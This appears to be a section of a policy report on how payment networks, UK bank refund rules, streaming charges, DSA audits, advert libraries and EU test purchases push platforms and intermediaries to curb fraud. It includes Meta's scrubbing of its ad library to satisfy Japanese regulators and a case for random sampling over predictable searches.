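When Meta blocked unverified advertisers in Taiwan, it could show many of their adverts in other countries and recover much of the revenue. It is harder for a company to make up revenue this way when each fraud costs it money. Visa and Mastercard can fine banks whose customers sell counterfeits, British banks must refund many customers who are tricked into sending money, and Spotify and Apple charge music distributors for fake plays.

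### How a complaint reaches the seller's bank

A brand owner who finds a website selling fakes usually can't tell which bank handles the seller's card payments. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, describe how it can find out and complain:

1. The brand owner makes a test purchase from the website with a payment card.
2. It sends the evidence to the card network.
3. The network traces the payment to the seller's bank and tells the bank to deal with the seller.
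4. If the violations continue, the network can fine the bank, and the fines rise each time. In the end it can stop the bank from opening card accounts for sellers at all.

The card network fines the bank, but the bank can often pass the cost on to the seller. Banks that accept risky sellers commonly hold back 10 per cent of the sellers' revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover disputes and fines. If a seller takes $1 million a month and the bank holds 10 per cent for 180 days, the bank has about $600,000 of the seller's money at any time. The seller can lose all of it when the account closes. Finding another bank can take weeks, whereas a seller can replace a blocked web address in minutes for a few dollars.

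### What happened to the sellers

Visa tightened its rules on online pharmacies and counterfeits in June 2011, and brand owners began making targeted complaints that November. McCoy and colleagues were already buying from such sellers, so they could observe what happened next.

Researchers studied 40 sales operations, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling counterfeit software. Each paid commissions to independent advertisers, many of them spammers, for bringing in customers. Over about two years the researchers tried to place 676 orders, and 429 went through. Thirty banks handled the payments, but most of the purchases passed through 12, in countries including Azerbaijan, China, Georgia, Latvia and Mauritius, according to Krebs on Security (2012), a security news site.

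With few exceptions, an account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The researchers then looked at their next purchase from the same operation, and compared it with what happened after accounts went out of use without a complaint:

| Next purchase | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
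| Never succeeded | 18% | 21% |

So the complaints mostly drove sellers to other banks. The share that stopped taking payments altogether was barely higher than without a complaint.

The software sellers did worse. No later purchase succeeded after 6 of the 16 software accounts that drew complaints, compared with 8 of the 44 that drew none. The numbers are small, but the sellers' own messages support them. One operation told its advertisers in November 2011 that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. On a Russian-language forum, someone wrote that "the sun is setting" on the trade, and wrote a week later that every operation had closed.

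McCoy and colleagues think this campaign worked because one large software company pursued every seller and then every new account the sellers opened. A bank that took on such a client could expect another complaint almost immediately. The medicine sellers were more numerous and more profitable, and the complaints against them were less thorough.

Many sellers adapted. Two software operations kept their banks by removing the complaining company's products, since only the brand owner could complain. Some pharmacies began to sell Viagra under its generic name. Others disguised what they were selling. In 2010 close to 90 per cent of the medicine payments carried the correct code for the type of business, but by the last two months of the study nearly 70 per cent carried a false one, such as cosmetics or groceries. One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental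 agency.

Sellers also tried to identify the investigators. Some telephoned new customers or asked for photo identification, which drove away real buyers as well. One advertiser said only about a tenth of his orders were now going through. In a later talk, *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, McCoy described how payment firms for counterfeiters shared blacklists of suspected test purchasers. By 2018 his team was finding specialists who set up shell companies and bank accounts for such sellers, according to Global Security Mag's *New York University Scientists Trace Cybercrime Banking Networks*.

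The study covers only Visa payments, and the researchers did not randomly choose which accounts drew complaints. It is still good evidence that threatening a bank with fines can make it drop a seller quickly. But this kind of enforcement depends on a brand owner to complain, and a book by an invented expert has no brand owner to do so.

### Civitai and the limits of payment pressure

Payment firms can also make an AI company change its rules. In 2025 they put pressure on Civitai, a website where people share AI models that generate images, including models trained to reproduce a particular person's face. The pressure concerned sexual content and real people's likenesses, not fraud.

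Civitai first tried to satisfy its payment firms with narrower changes. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, it banned several kinds of sexual content, stopped people from earning money from real people's likenesses and made that material harder to find. These changes were not enough, and Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) told users that its card processor was about to stop serving it. An update said that the processor had left a day early "without warning."

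On 22 May Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) called this a requirement for continuing talks with specialist payment companies. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, so payment pressure may not have been the only reason. The timing suggests that payment pressure was more urgent than the laws, because the site had just lost its card payments and had to finish the removals that week.

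Payment firms had not always been so strict. An earlier 404 Media report, *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn*, found that Stripe processed payments for sites used to make sexual images of people without their consent, while it refused to serve adult businesses.

Users responded to the ban by copying more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, a much larger site for sharing AI tools, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Civitai no longer hosted them, but anyone who knew where to look could still download them.

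The ban applied to images of any real person in any context, even those suitable for children, so respectful portraits had to be removed along with abusive ones. A payment firm has little reason to distinguish between them, since it earns only a small fee on each sale and may face fines or bad publicity if it makes a mistake.

Critics object that private companies are deciding what people may sell online, even when it is legal. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* makes this case about the games site Itch.io, while accepting that people had used some of Civitai's models to cause real harm. Civitai's card processor stopped serving it, whereas a court would first have had to identify a law that Civitai had broken and hear its defence.

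This objection is weaker for a shop that takes money and sends nothing, because nobody has a legitimate interest in keeping it open. But a payment firm can mistake an honest shop for a fraudulent one, and a shop that can't take cards may go out of business before it can prove its innocence.

### British banks and refunds for tricked customers

Since October 2024, Britain has required banks and other payment firms to refund most people whom a fraudster persuades to make a domestic bank transfer. The victim's bank pays the refund, and the bank that received the money reimburses it for half.

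Suppose a customer transfers £5,000 to a fake investment adviser. Her bank normally has five business days to refund her and may deduct up to £100. If it returns £4,900, her bank and the fraudster's bank each end up paying £2,450, less anything they recover from the fraudster's account. The EU's narrower refund rule would not cover her loss.

The British rule has large gaps. It excludes international transfers, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and, in most cases, transfers between a customer's own accounts. It also excludes card payments, which have their own dispute system, and ordinary complaints about poor goods. A bank can refuse a customer who was too careless, unless a vulnerability affected her ability to protect herself. The most a bank must refund is £85,000. Which? reports in *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* that the regulator had planned a limit of £415,000 but cut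 it after parts of the banking industry raised concerns.

The Payment Systems Regulator (2026), which introduced the rule, reports that victims got back £316 million in the rule's first 18 months, or 88 per cent of the money lost in claims that qualified. But customers made about 438,300 claims, of which only 301,500 qualified. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, used a broader measure of losses and found that the share refunded had risen from 54 to 65 per cent. The share at individual firms ranged from 21 to 94 per cent, partly because they recorded scams differently.

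### Did the refunds reduce fraud?

Frontier Economics estimates that the value of these scams was 21 per cent lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. All the banks came under the rule at the same time, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with.

The differences between firms are more persuasive. Before the rule, the bank that received stolen money generally paid nothing. The five firms that had received the most fraud, relative to their total payments, cut their rates by 52 to 94 per cent. The five that had received the least cut theirs by at most 23 per cent, and some made no cut. The firms with the most to lose improved the most, as expected if the rule was working. Some of the gap might have appeared without the rule, because a firm with an unusually bad record in one period often does better in the next.

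One firm that had not belonged to the earlier voluntary refund scheme told Frontier Economics that its chief executive had ordered a review of its controls because of the new liability. It then introduced machine-learning checks, delayed riskier payments and monitored incoming payments more closely for stolen money. Its losses were about half what it had forecast.

Fraudsters seem to have shifted some of their activity to payments the rule doesn't cover. Losses on international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that increase, the increase would offset more than half of the £73 million fall. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but they were already growing before the rule took effect.

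This makes the overall benefit uncertain. Frontier Economics puts the banks' extra costs at £44 million to £56 million a year, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If it adds £18 million for scams that victims have yet to report and subtracts the £39 million rise in international losses, the result is between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. It still thinks the true benefit is probably positive, because AI and the growth of online payments would otherwise have increased fraud.

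There is little sign so far that refunds make customers careless, which is a common worry. Banks rejected about 3 per cent of claims for lack of caution, and in a January 2025 survey only 24 per cent of consumers knew about the refund rule. Carelessness could become more of a problem as more people learn about the rule.

### Why the banks report that fraud is rising

The banks' trade association reports the opposite trend. Losses from payments that customers were tricked into making rose by 19 per cent in 2025, to £576.4 million, according to PYMNTS's *UK APP Fraud Jumps 19% as Scammers Abuse Online Platforms*. They rose again in the first half of 2026, to £316 million, 22 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

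Much of the disagreement comes from how the two sources date a scam. Frontier Economics uses the date the victim sends the money, while UK Finance (2026) uses the date the bank closes the claim. Someone who invests with a fake adviser in early 2024 may not realise it was a scam until late 2025, so the loss falls before the rule in Frontier Economics' figures and after it in UK Finance's. When Frontier Economics left out investment scams and used claim dates, the two sets of figures broadly agreed. UK Finance's figures also include business and international payments, which the rule mostly doesn't cover.

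Frontier Economics counted only losses that victims reported within six months, so it can't yet tell whether investment scams fell. Refunds reached £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the highest since the rule began, so the regulator's figures don't show a continuing decline. The early fall looks real for scams that people notice quickly, but it is unclear whether it has lasted.

### The case for making platforms pay too

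The banks argue that they are paying for fraud that starts on other companies' services. In 2025, 66 per cent of cases began online and accounted for 32 per cent of losses, according to PYMNTS. Another 17 per cent began with a call or text and accounted for 28 per cent. The average case therefore cost about £1,100 if it began online and about £3,800 if it began by phone.

UK Finance has called for technology and telecoms companies to help pay for refunds. In its *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, it also asks for marketplaces to verify their sellers and offer secure payments, and for the largest platforms to face the strictest duties.

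Banks would save money if platforms shared the bill, but their argument is still reasonable. A bank sees a customer sending £1,100 to a stranger, which may look like any other payment, while the platform may have seen the fake video, the new advertising account and complaints from earlier victims. If the platform pays nothing, it has no financial reason to use that information. But making it pay for every scam that began on its service could go too far, because some begin with an ordinary private message that the platform had no good reason to suspect.

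The UK government has so far preferred checks on advertisers to refunds for victims. On 1 December 2026 it backed proposals from Ofcom, the communications regulator, to make it harder for scammers to open advertising accounts and for banned advertisers to return, according to Anadolu Agency's *UK backs tougher rules to make tech firms tackle online financial scams*. Platforms that failed to comply could be fined but would not have to refund victims.

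### Charges for artificial streaming

Distributors that upload independent musicians' songs often take a small fee or a share of the income, so they earn money from fraudsters as well as real musicians.

Apple introduced penalties for artificial streaming in 2022. It withheld royalties for the artificial plays and charged the distributor a further 5 to 25 per cent of what those plays would have earned. Spotify announced its own charge in November 2023 and began applying it in 2024. Distributors have told artists that the charge is about €10 a month for each track whose plays Spotify judges to be more than 90 per cent artificial.

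Spreading fraudulent plays across more AI-made tracks increases a per-track charge but not Apple's percentage charge. Michael Smith, who used bots to play his own songs, planned to earn about $99,000 a month. If he had spread his plays across 10,000 AI-made tracks on one service, each would have earned about $10 a month, and a charge of €10 a track would have come to roughly as much as the whole scheme earned. With only 100 tracks, the charge would have come to about 1 per cent of earnings. Apple's highest rate would have cost him about $25,000 in either case.

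Spotify's charge therefore falls most heavily on the tactic that AI made cheap. A fraudster can avoid the charge by mixing in enough genuine plays to keep the artificial share below 90 per cent, but genuine listeners are harder to get than AI-made songs.

The same threshold is hard on little-known musicians. If bots play a song 1,000 times and real listeners play it 50 times, about 95 per cent of its plays are artificial and the charge applies. At half a cent a play, the genuine plays earn the musician 25 cents. If the song had 1,000 real plays, the bot plays would be only half the total and there would be no charge.

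Some independent musicians say they lost songs or received penalties after a stranger added their music to a playlist that bots were playing. Fraudsters have a reason to do this, because a playlist that includes real artists looks less suspicious. The musician may not know about it until the distributor sends a warning.

Several distributors pass Spotify's charge on to the artist, who generally has to appeal to the distributor because their contract is with that company. The distributor may have only Spotify's word that the plays were fake. It also has little reason to spend an hour of staff time contesting a €10 charge, particularly if the artist is paying it. Artists can try to protect themselves by reporting suspicious playlists early, but they will find it hard to prove that they didn't buy the fake plays.

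There is little evidence that the charges work. Apple said in 2023 that manipulation had fallen by 30 per cent since it introduced its penalties, but it can count only the manipulation it detects. In June 2023 several large distributors, including TuneCore, DistroKid and CD Baby, joined an alliance to share information about suspected fraudsters. They joined after Apple's penalties began and before Spotify announced its charge, so Apple's penalties may have encouraged them. But distributors had some reason to act before the penalties, since one warned Smith about suspicious plays in 2018. Distributors have published little about how many uploads they now reject.

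### Who detects, who pays and who can appeal

| | Card complaints | British bank refunds | Streaming charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who detects the fraud | The brand owner, through a test purchase | The victim, or the banks' software before the money leaves | The streaming service's software |
| Who pays first | The seller's bank | The customer's bank, which recovers half from the receiving bank | The distributor |
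| Who may pay in the end | The seller, from money the bank held back | Both banks, or the victim if the claim fails | The artist |
| Who can appeal | The seller can argue with its bank or look for another | The customer can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, an independent body | The artist can ask the distributor |

Of the three rules, only the British one compensates victims or gives them an independent appeal. Its cost is also the hardest for an intermediary to pass on. A seller's bank can take a fine out of the seller's money and a distributor can bill the artist, but a British bank rarely gets much back from the fraudster. Banks recovered only 16 per cent of the value of qualifying claims, so to save money they had to prevent fraudulent payments.

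Passing the penalty on to the musician works well when the musician is the fraudster. When the software has made a mistake, an honest musician pays and the distributor loses nothing, so the distributor has little reason to check.

All three penalties fall on companies that handle the money. The platform that sold the advert pays nothing under any of them, and even when a British bank stops a customer's payment in time, the advert may keep running and reach other people.

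## Audits and public advert libraries: whether outside checks change behaviour

Refund rules and streaming charges make a company pay after a fraud has got through. The Digital Services Act (DSA) also tries to deal with the problem earlier by requiring the largest platforms to study the risks their services create and let outsiders check that work. These checks are much less useful if the platform can predict or choose what they will look at.

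### How the Act's checks work

The strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, Amazon's marketplace and Temu. A platform can keep the hosting exemption for a particular fraudulent advert and still break these duties, because they concern how it runs the whole service. Each year:

1. The platform assesses the "systemic risks" of its service, such as the spread of illegal products, and takes steps to reduce them.
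2. An audit firm that the platform chooses and pays checks whether it has met its duties.
3. The platform publishes the audit report. If the result is not fully positive, it must follow the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't.

*The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a study of the law's effect on online advertising, explains that the duty to reduce risks can require a platform to change its advertising systems.

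These platforms must also run a public advert library, which lets anyone search for adverts and see who placed them, who paid and how many people they reached. Adverts stay in the library for a year after they last run. If the platform removes an advert for breaking the law or its own rules, the library keeps a record of the removal but no longer shows the advert.

The European Commission can demand information, interview people and carry out inspections. It can accept binding promises from a platform or fine it up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover. A platform that breaks the rules on assessing risks must then submit an action plan. A board of national regulators has a month to comment on the plan, and the Commission has another month to decide. If the platform doesn't comply, the Commission can impose further penalties that grow over time.

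### What the published audits found

Audits are meant to address doubts about platforms' transparency reports. Critics have often questioned whether the companies' own figures are complete, according to *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), which examines the audits of 19 very large platforms and search engines.

The auditor grades each requirement "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and a single negative makes the overall opinion negative. Amazon (2025) published one such audit for the year to June 2025, in which the auditor judged the company partly against benchmarks that Amazon supplied. Even a platform with a 98 per cent chance of passing each of 100 separate requirements would pass them all only about 13 per cent of the time. KPMG (2025), an accounting firm that carries out some of the audits, says every report in the first round contained some reservation. The overall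 grade therefore does little to distinguish a platform full of scams from one with a minor procedural failing, such as sending letters late.

In the second round, platforms most often failed in their duty to tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how they can challenge it. KPMG found that 43 per cent of the audit reports were negative on this point and another 19 per cent were positive with comments. This duty matters to people who report fraud, since platforms ignored nearly a fifth of the scam adverts in BEUC's test. But it doesn't require the decision to be right, so a platform could pass while leaving scams up, as long as it promptly told the people who reported them.

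KPMG found that platforms had trouble in both years with their terms and conditions, reporting systems and transparency reports. The audits seem to have changed little in these areas, but different platforms may have failed each year, so this doesn't prove that any one company ignored its auditor.

Some auditors also gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, on the ground that the Commission might later know more. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticises this practice and finds nothing in the Act that allows it. The Commission has been investigating Meta over deceptive adverts since April 2024, so an auditor who followed this practice would give no conclusion on Meta's handling of them.

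A consumer group's check of traders' identity details was more revealing. The Act requires marketplaces to collect a trader's name, contact details and registration number, and to show some of this to shoppers. The German consumer federation vzbv (2025) checked ten marketplaces and found gaps on all of them, including contradictory details and missing registration numbers. It saw no reason for the gaps, given how much information the marketplaces collect when traders sign up. Three of the ten, Amazon, AliExpress and Zalando, had already been audited.

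One possible reason the audits are weak is that platforms pay for them. The Act limits this conflict of interest by barring auditors from charging fees that depend on the result, working for the same platform for more than ten years in a row, or auditing matters on which they have recently advised it. But an accounting firm still has reason to keep a large client happy, and EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Google Search and Pinterest in the first round.

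Auditors' lack of expertise may matter as much. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) compared audits of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found that their methods were inconsistent and their technical depth varied. An auditor who only reads a platform's policies will learn little about how many scams its software misses.

### How Meta prepared for Japan's searches

An advert library avoids some of these problems because regulators can look for fraud themselves. Meta launched its library in 2018, years before the Act required one, and made it available outside Europe too.

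In 2024 Japanese regulators were angry about obvious scams on Facebook and Instagram, including AI-made celebrity endorsements. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser. Its staff realised that the regulators were using Meta's public advert library as a "simple test" of how well the company dealt with scams, according to the Reuters investigation in Carrier Management.

Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find fraudulent adverts in the library. They then ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the adverts that looked fraudulent. Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 such adverts a week, and on the last four days of the effort they found none. According to internal documents, the aim was to change the "prevalence perception" of scams and make problem adverts "not findable" for "regulators, investigators,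 and journalists."

Takayuki Kobayashi, a prominent member of Japan's ruling party, told a local news outlet that fraudulent adverts were already decreasing. Japan did not introduce the verification law that Meta had feared. Meta's staff considered their effort to clean up the search results a success, but the ministry responsible declined to comment, so it is unclear how much the cleaner results influenced the decision.

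Meta then used the method elsewhere, including in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. Staff built a "vast keyword list by country" to imitate what regulators might type. They considered removing keyword search altogether, but Meta decided against it because it feared regulators' reaction. Instead, it made searches show only active adverts by default, which hid those it had already blocked. It also rescanned every advert that appeared in a new search, so its software could catch frauds it had missed the first time.

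These methods became part of what staff called a "general global playbook" for delaying verification laws. Under it, Meta would offer a voluntary scheme about a year before it expected a law, and ask for time to try it. Six months later it would verify only "new and risky" advertisers. If the government still required verification for all advertisers, Meta would ask for an extension. In Taiwan, where staff expected fines to exceed Meta's local profits, the company complied.

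Meta's spokesman Andy Stone denied that the clean-up was misleading, saying Meta had deleted the adverts from its services as well as the library. When fewer scams appear in the library, he said, "there are fewer scam ads on the platform."

Stone is right that deleting the adverts protected anyone who would otherwise have seen them. But the deletions could make the library look much cleaner than the platform as a whole. Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called the practice "regulatory theater."

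### Predictable and random samples

Suppose a platform is running 100,000 adverts and 10,000 of them are scams. A regulator always uses the same few search terms, which return 1,000 adverts, half of them scams. The platform learns the terms and deletes those 500 scams. (These figures are illustrative.)

| | Before the deletions | After the deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Scams running | 10,000 | 9,500 |
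| Scams found by the regulator's usual searches | 500 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |
| Scams expected in a random sample of 1,000 adverts | 100 | about 95 |

The regulator's searches suggest that the platform has eliminated scams, even though it has removed only 5 per cent of them. A random sample would still contain roughly 95 scams, give or take about 20. To reduce that to 10, the platform would have to delete about 9,100 scams, 18 times as many as it needed to delete to pass the usual searches. Random sampling therefore gives the platform a reason to reduce fraud everywhere.

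A predictable sample also leaves out new kinds of scam. A fraudster who used AI to replace a famous face with an obscure one would escape both the regulator's searches and the platform's copies of those searches.

The search terms are hard to keep secret because the platform runs the search engine and can record what people type. A regulator could instead require the platform to list every advert it showed in the previous week, then choose from the list at random, when it would be too late for the platform to delete the embarrassing ones.

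The platform could still leave adverts off the list, but the regulator could check for this by asking volunteers to save the adverts they see and comparing a random sample of those with the list. If the platform had omitted a tenth of its adverts, a sample of 50 would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of containing only listed adverts.

The regulator would also do better to sample views than adverts, because one scam advert may reach millions of people while another reaches nobody.

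### Temu and the Commission's test purchases

In its investigation of Temu, the Commission has recently used evidence from test purchases, which a platform can't easily prepare for. It hired an independent organisation to make the purchases, and a very high percentage of the phone chargers failed basic safety tests. Many of the baby toys had illegal levels of chemicals or contained parts that could choke a child.

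These results contradicted Temu's own 2024 risk assessment, which relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about Temu. The Commission fined the company €200 million in May 2026 (European Commission, *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

The test purchases concentrated on products likely to have problems, as the GAO's purchases of counterfeits did, so they don't show how much of Temu's stock is dangerous. But the Commission was trying to show that Temu had underestimated the risk, and finding many unsafe items where Temu should have looked was enough for that.

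Temu called the fine disproportionate and said that its first assessment did not reflect its current systems (Jahangir, *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*, 2026). On 26 October the Commission backed Temu's plan to put things right, in which the company promised stronger action (Euronews, *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan*, 2026). New test purchases would be needed to find out whether the fine has changed what Temu sells as well as what it promises.

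### AliExpress's promises and its fine

The Commission tried a different approach with AliExpress, the marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. In June 2025 it accepted a set of promises from AliExpress and made them legally binding for five years. The European Commission's *Commission makes AliExpress’ commitments under the Digital Services Act binding* (2025) lists them. AliExpress agreed to:

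- check sellers' identities more thoroughly and make their details available from each product page;
- hire outside specialists to look for "hidden links", which are fake listings that sellers use to sell illegal goods, usually counterfeits;
- vet the partners it pays to promote products, and penalise those who break the rules;
- keep an up-to-date advert library that people can search and download data from;
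- give researchers access to public data.

Even a random sample of listings can miss fraud that uses hidden links. A listing might show a plain phone case, while buyers who found it through a social media post know they will receive a fake designer bag. An inspector would have to sample completed orders or watch the social media posts to discover the fraud.

An AliExpress team monitors whether the company keeps its promises, and an independent Monitoring Trustee reports to the Commission. The trustee's reports were due in November 2025 and after the first and second years, or sooner if something looked wrong. Breaking a promise automatically counts as breaking the Act, so the Commission wouldn't have to prove again that the underlying conduct was illegal.

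Chapman (2025), in *Lessons From AliExpress' Binding Commitments Under EU's Digital Services Act*, objects that the public version of the promises has no measurable targets. A promise of "more robust" identity checks, for example, doesn't specify what share of false identities the checks must catch. Chapman wanted targets and outside verification alongside AliExpress's internal monitoring. The trustee supplies some of that verification, but will struggle to judge success without an agreed measure.

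In July 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million, the largest penalty so far under the Act. The fine covered conduct up to June 2025, when AliExpress had only just made its promises, so it does not show that they failed. It also concerned the general spread of illegal and counterfeit goods, which the promises had not settled.

According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the Commission found that AliExpress had overestimated how well its detection software worked and underestimated its moderators' workload. It also found that AliExpress often recommended or advertised illegal products before removing them, and did not properly measure whether removed products came back in similar forms. Sellers could avoid checks by putting a product in the wrong category. Ernicke, in *Digital Services Act*, adds that AliExpress had judged its performance by a single measure that covered only part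 of its moderation work.

That resembles the problem with Amazon's 99.9 per cent figure. The European board of regulators also reported in July 2026 that outsiders consistently found risks that platforms' own assessments had missed, according to Jahangir (2026) in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*.

AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and said it did not reflect the company's improvements. The company had until 20 October to submit an action plan, so the Commission's decision on the plan should come by about 20 December.

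### The cases against Meta and Booking.com

In its December 2026 preliminary findings against Meta, the European Commission applied similar reasoning to scam adverts. It says millions of deceptive adverts were viewed billions of times in the EU. If it is right that the risk stayed largely the same through four annual assessments, writing those assessments did little to change Meta's behaviour.

Its evidence included Meta's replies to questions, outside research, and complaints passed on by regulators in Ireland, the Czech Republic and Austria. Besides verifying advertisers, the Commission suggests that Meta should:

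- let people report large numbers of suspected scam adverts easily;
- exchange warnings with banks before fraud spreads;
- give human reviewers better training and resources;
- use the best available evidence on scammers' tactics in its risk assessments.

The first of these would have helped Finanzfluss, which needed a full-time employee to report fakes to Meta. Meta can now examine the Commission's file and reply in writing. The Commission will consult the board of national regulators before it decides whether to fine the company.

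On 21 October the European Commission opened an investigation into Booking.com, the accommodation website. It will examine listings for properties that don't exist and scams in which fraudsters use guests' booking details to request payments, according to the Commission's *Commission to investigate how Booking.com combats scams and fraud*.

The third part of the case concerns hotels and hosts that pay a higher commission to appear nearer the top of search results. Xinhua's *EU opens probe into Booking.com over scams, advertising transparency* (2026) reports that the Commission will check whether Booking.com clearly labels these listings as adverts. Paid ranking could favour fraudsters, as an advertising auction can, because someone with no rooms to maintain can afford a higher commission than a real hotel. The Commission has not alleged that this happened, and opening a case does not mean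 that it will find a breach.

All of these cases have been slow. The Commission took 19 months to fine Temu, 28 months to fine AliExpress, and more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings against Meta. Enforcement this slow can't stop a particular fraud, though it can change a platform's systems.

### Ofcom's draft code

Britain's Online Safety Act, passed in 2023, requires large platforms to deal with fraudulent adverts, but that part of the law is not yet in force. In July 2026 Ofcom published a draft code with 40 measures (Lipson, 2026, *Big Tech must tackle scam ads or face fines*). Platforms would have to ban fraudulent advertisers, stop them from opening new accounts, and check for anyone posing as a real business.

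This is more specific than the EU's approach, which leaves each platform to assess its own risks and choose its own remedies. A specific rule is easier to check. For example, an inspector can try to open a new account after a ban, without having to judge whether the platform's whole strategy is reasonable. But a fixed list of measures can go out of date as fraudsters change their methods, and a platform might follow it and do nothing about frauds the list doesn't cover.

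The maximum fine would be £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ten per cent of Meta's 2024 revenue would roughly equal the leaked estimate of its income from adverts for scams and banned goods. Meta is challenging Ofcom in court to reduce the possible fines. Ofcom expects to publish the final code in 2027 but has told platforms not to wait for it.

### The EU's voluntary agreement on counterfeits

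Europe had an earlier system of outside checks for counterfeits. In 2011 the Commission brokered the Memorandum of Understanding on the Sale of Counterfeit Goods on the Internet, an agreement between online marketplaces and brand owners. The marketplaces agreed to remove fakes that brands reported and to take steps of their own to keep fakes off their sites. The brands agreed to report fakes accurately and to pursue the people who made them.

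A 2016 revision added indicators to measure progress. Brand owners search the marketplaces for their products and count the suspected fakes. The marketplaces report how many listings they removed and how many of those they found without a complaint. The Commission publishes the combined results without saying which marketplaces did well or badly.

The brand owners' searches are the more useful indicator because they can reveal fakes that the marketplaces missed. But a marketplace that learned which products a brand searched for could clean up those results first, as Meta did in Japan. The count of removals has the same weakness as Amazon's count of seized goods.

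Combining the results also protects the worst performer. If four marketplaces of equal size each had 2 per cent fakes and a fifth had 32 per cent, the published average would be 8 per cent, and shoppers wouldn't know which site to avoid. The agreement carries no fine, so a marketplace that does badly mainly risks a lawsuit or a complaint from a brand.

### Who chooses the sample and who pays

| Check | Who chooses what to examine | Who pays | What the public sees | What follows a failure |
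|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly DSA audit | The auditor, using the platform's records | The platform | A report, with some parts removed | The platform must act on the advice or explain why not |
| Advert library | Anyone who searches, though the platform can see the searches | The platform runs it; searchers give their time | The adverts still in the library | Nothing automatic |
| The Commission's test purchases | A testing organisation hired by the Commission | The Commission | A summary of the results | A possible fine and an action plan |
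| AliExpress's promises | AliExpress, outside specialists and the trustee | Mostly AliExpress | The promises, but few results | A breach of the Act, with possible fines |
| Counterfeit agreement | Brand owners | Brands and marketplaces | Combined figures | No fine |

Of these checks, test purchases have had the clearest consequences, since they helped the Commission fine Temu and led the company to submit a plan. They are also the hardest for a platform to prepare for, as long as the buyers use ordinary accounts and vary what they buy. Advert libraries could be almost as good as evidence if regulators could download them in full and draw their own random samples.

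Letting a platform choose who checks it is a bigger problem than having it pay for the check. The DSA already allows the Commission to charge very large platforms an annual fee for supervising them, so a platform can help pay for tests it doesn't control. The tests need not be expensive. If buying and testing an item cost €100, the Commission could test 2,000 items for €200,000, a thousandth of Temu's fine.
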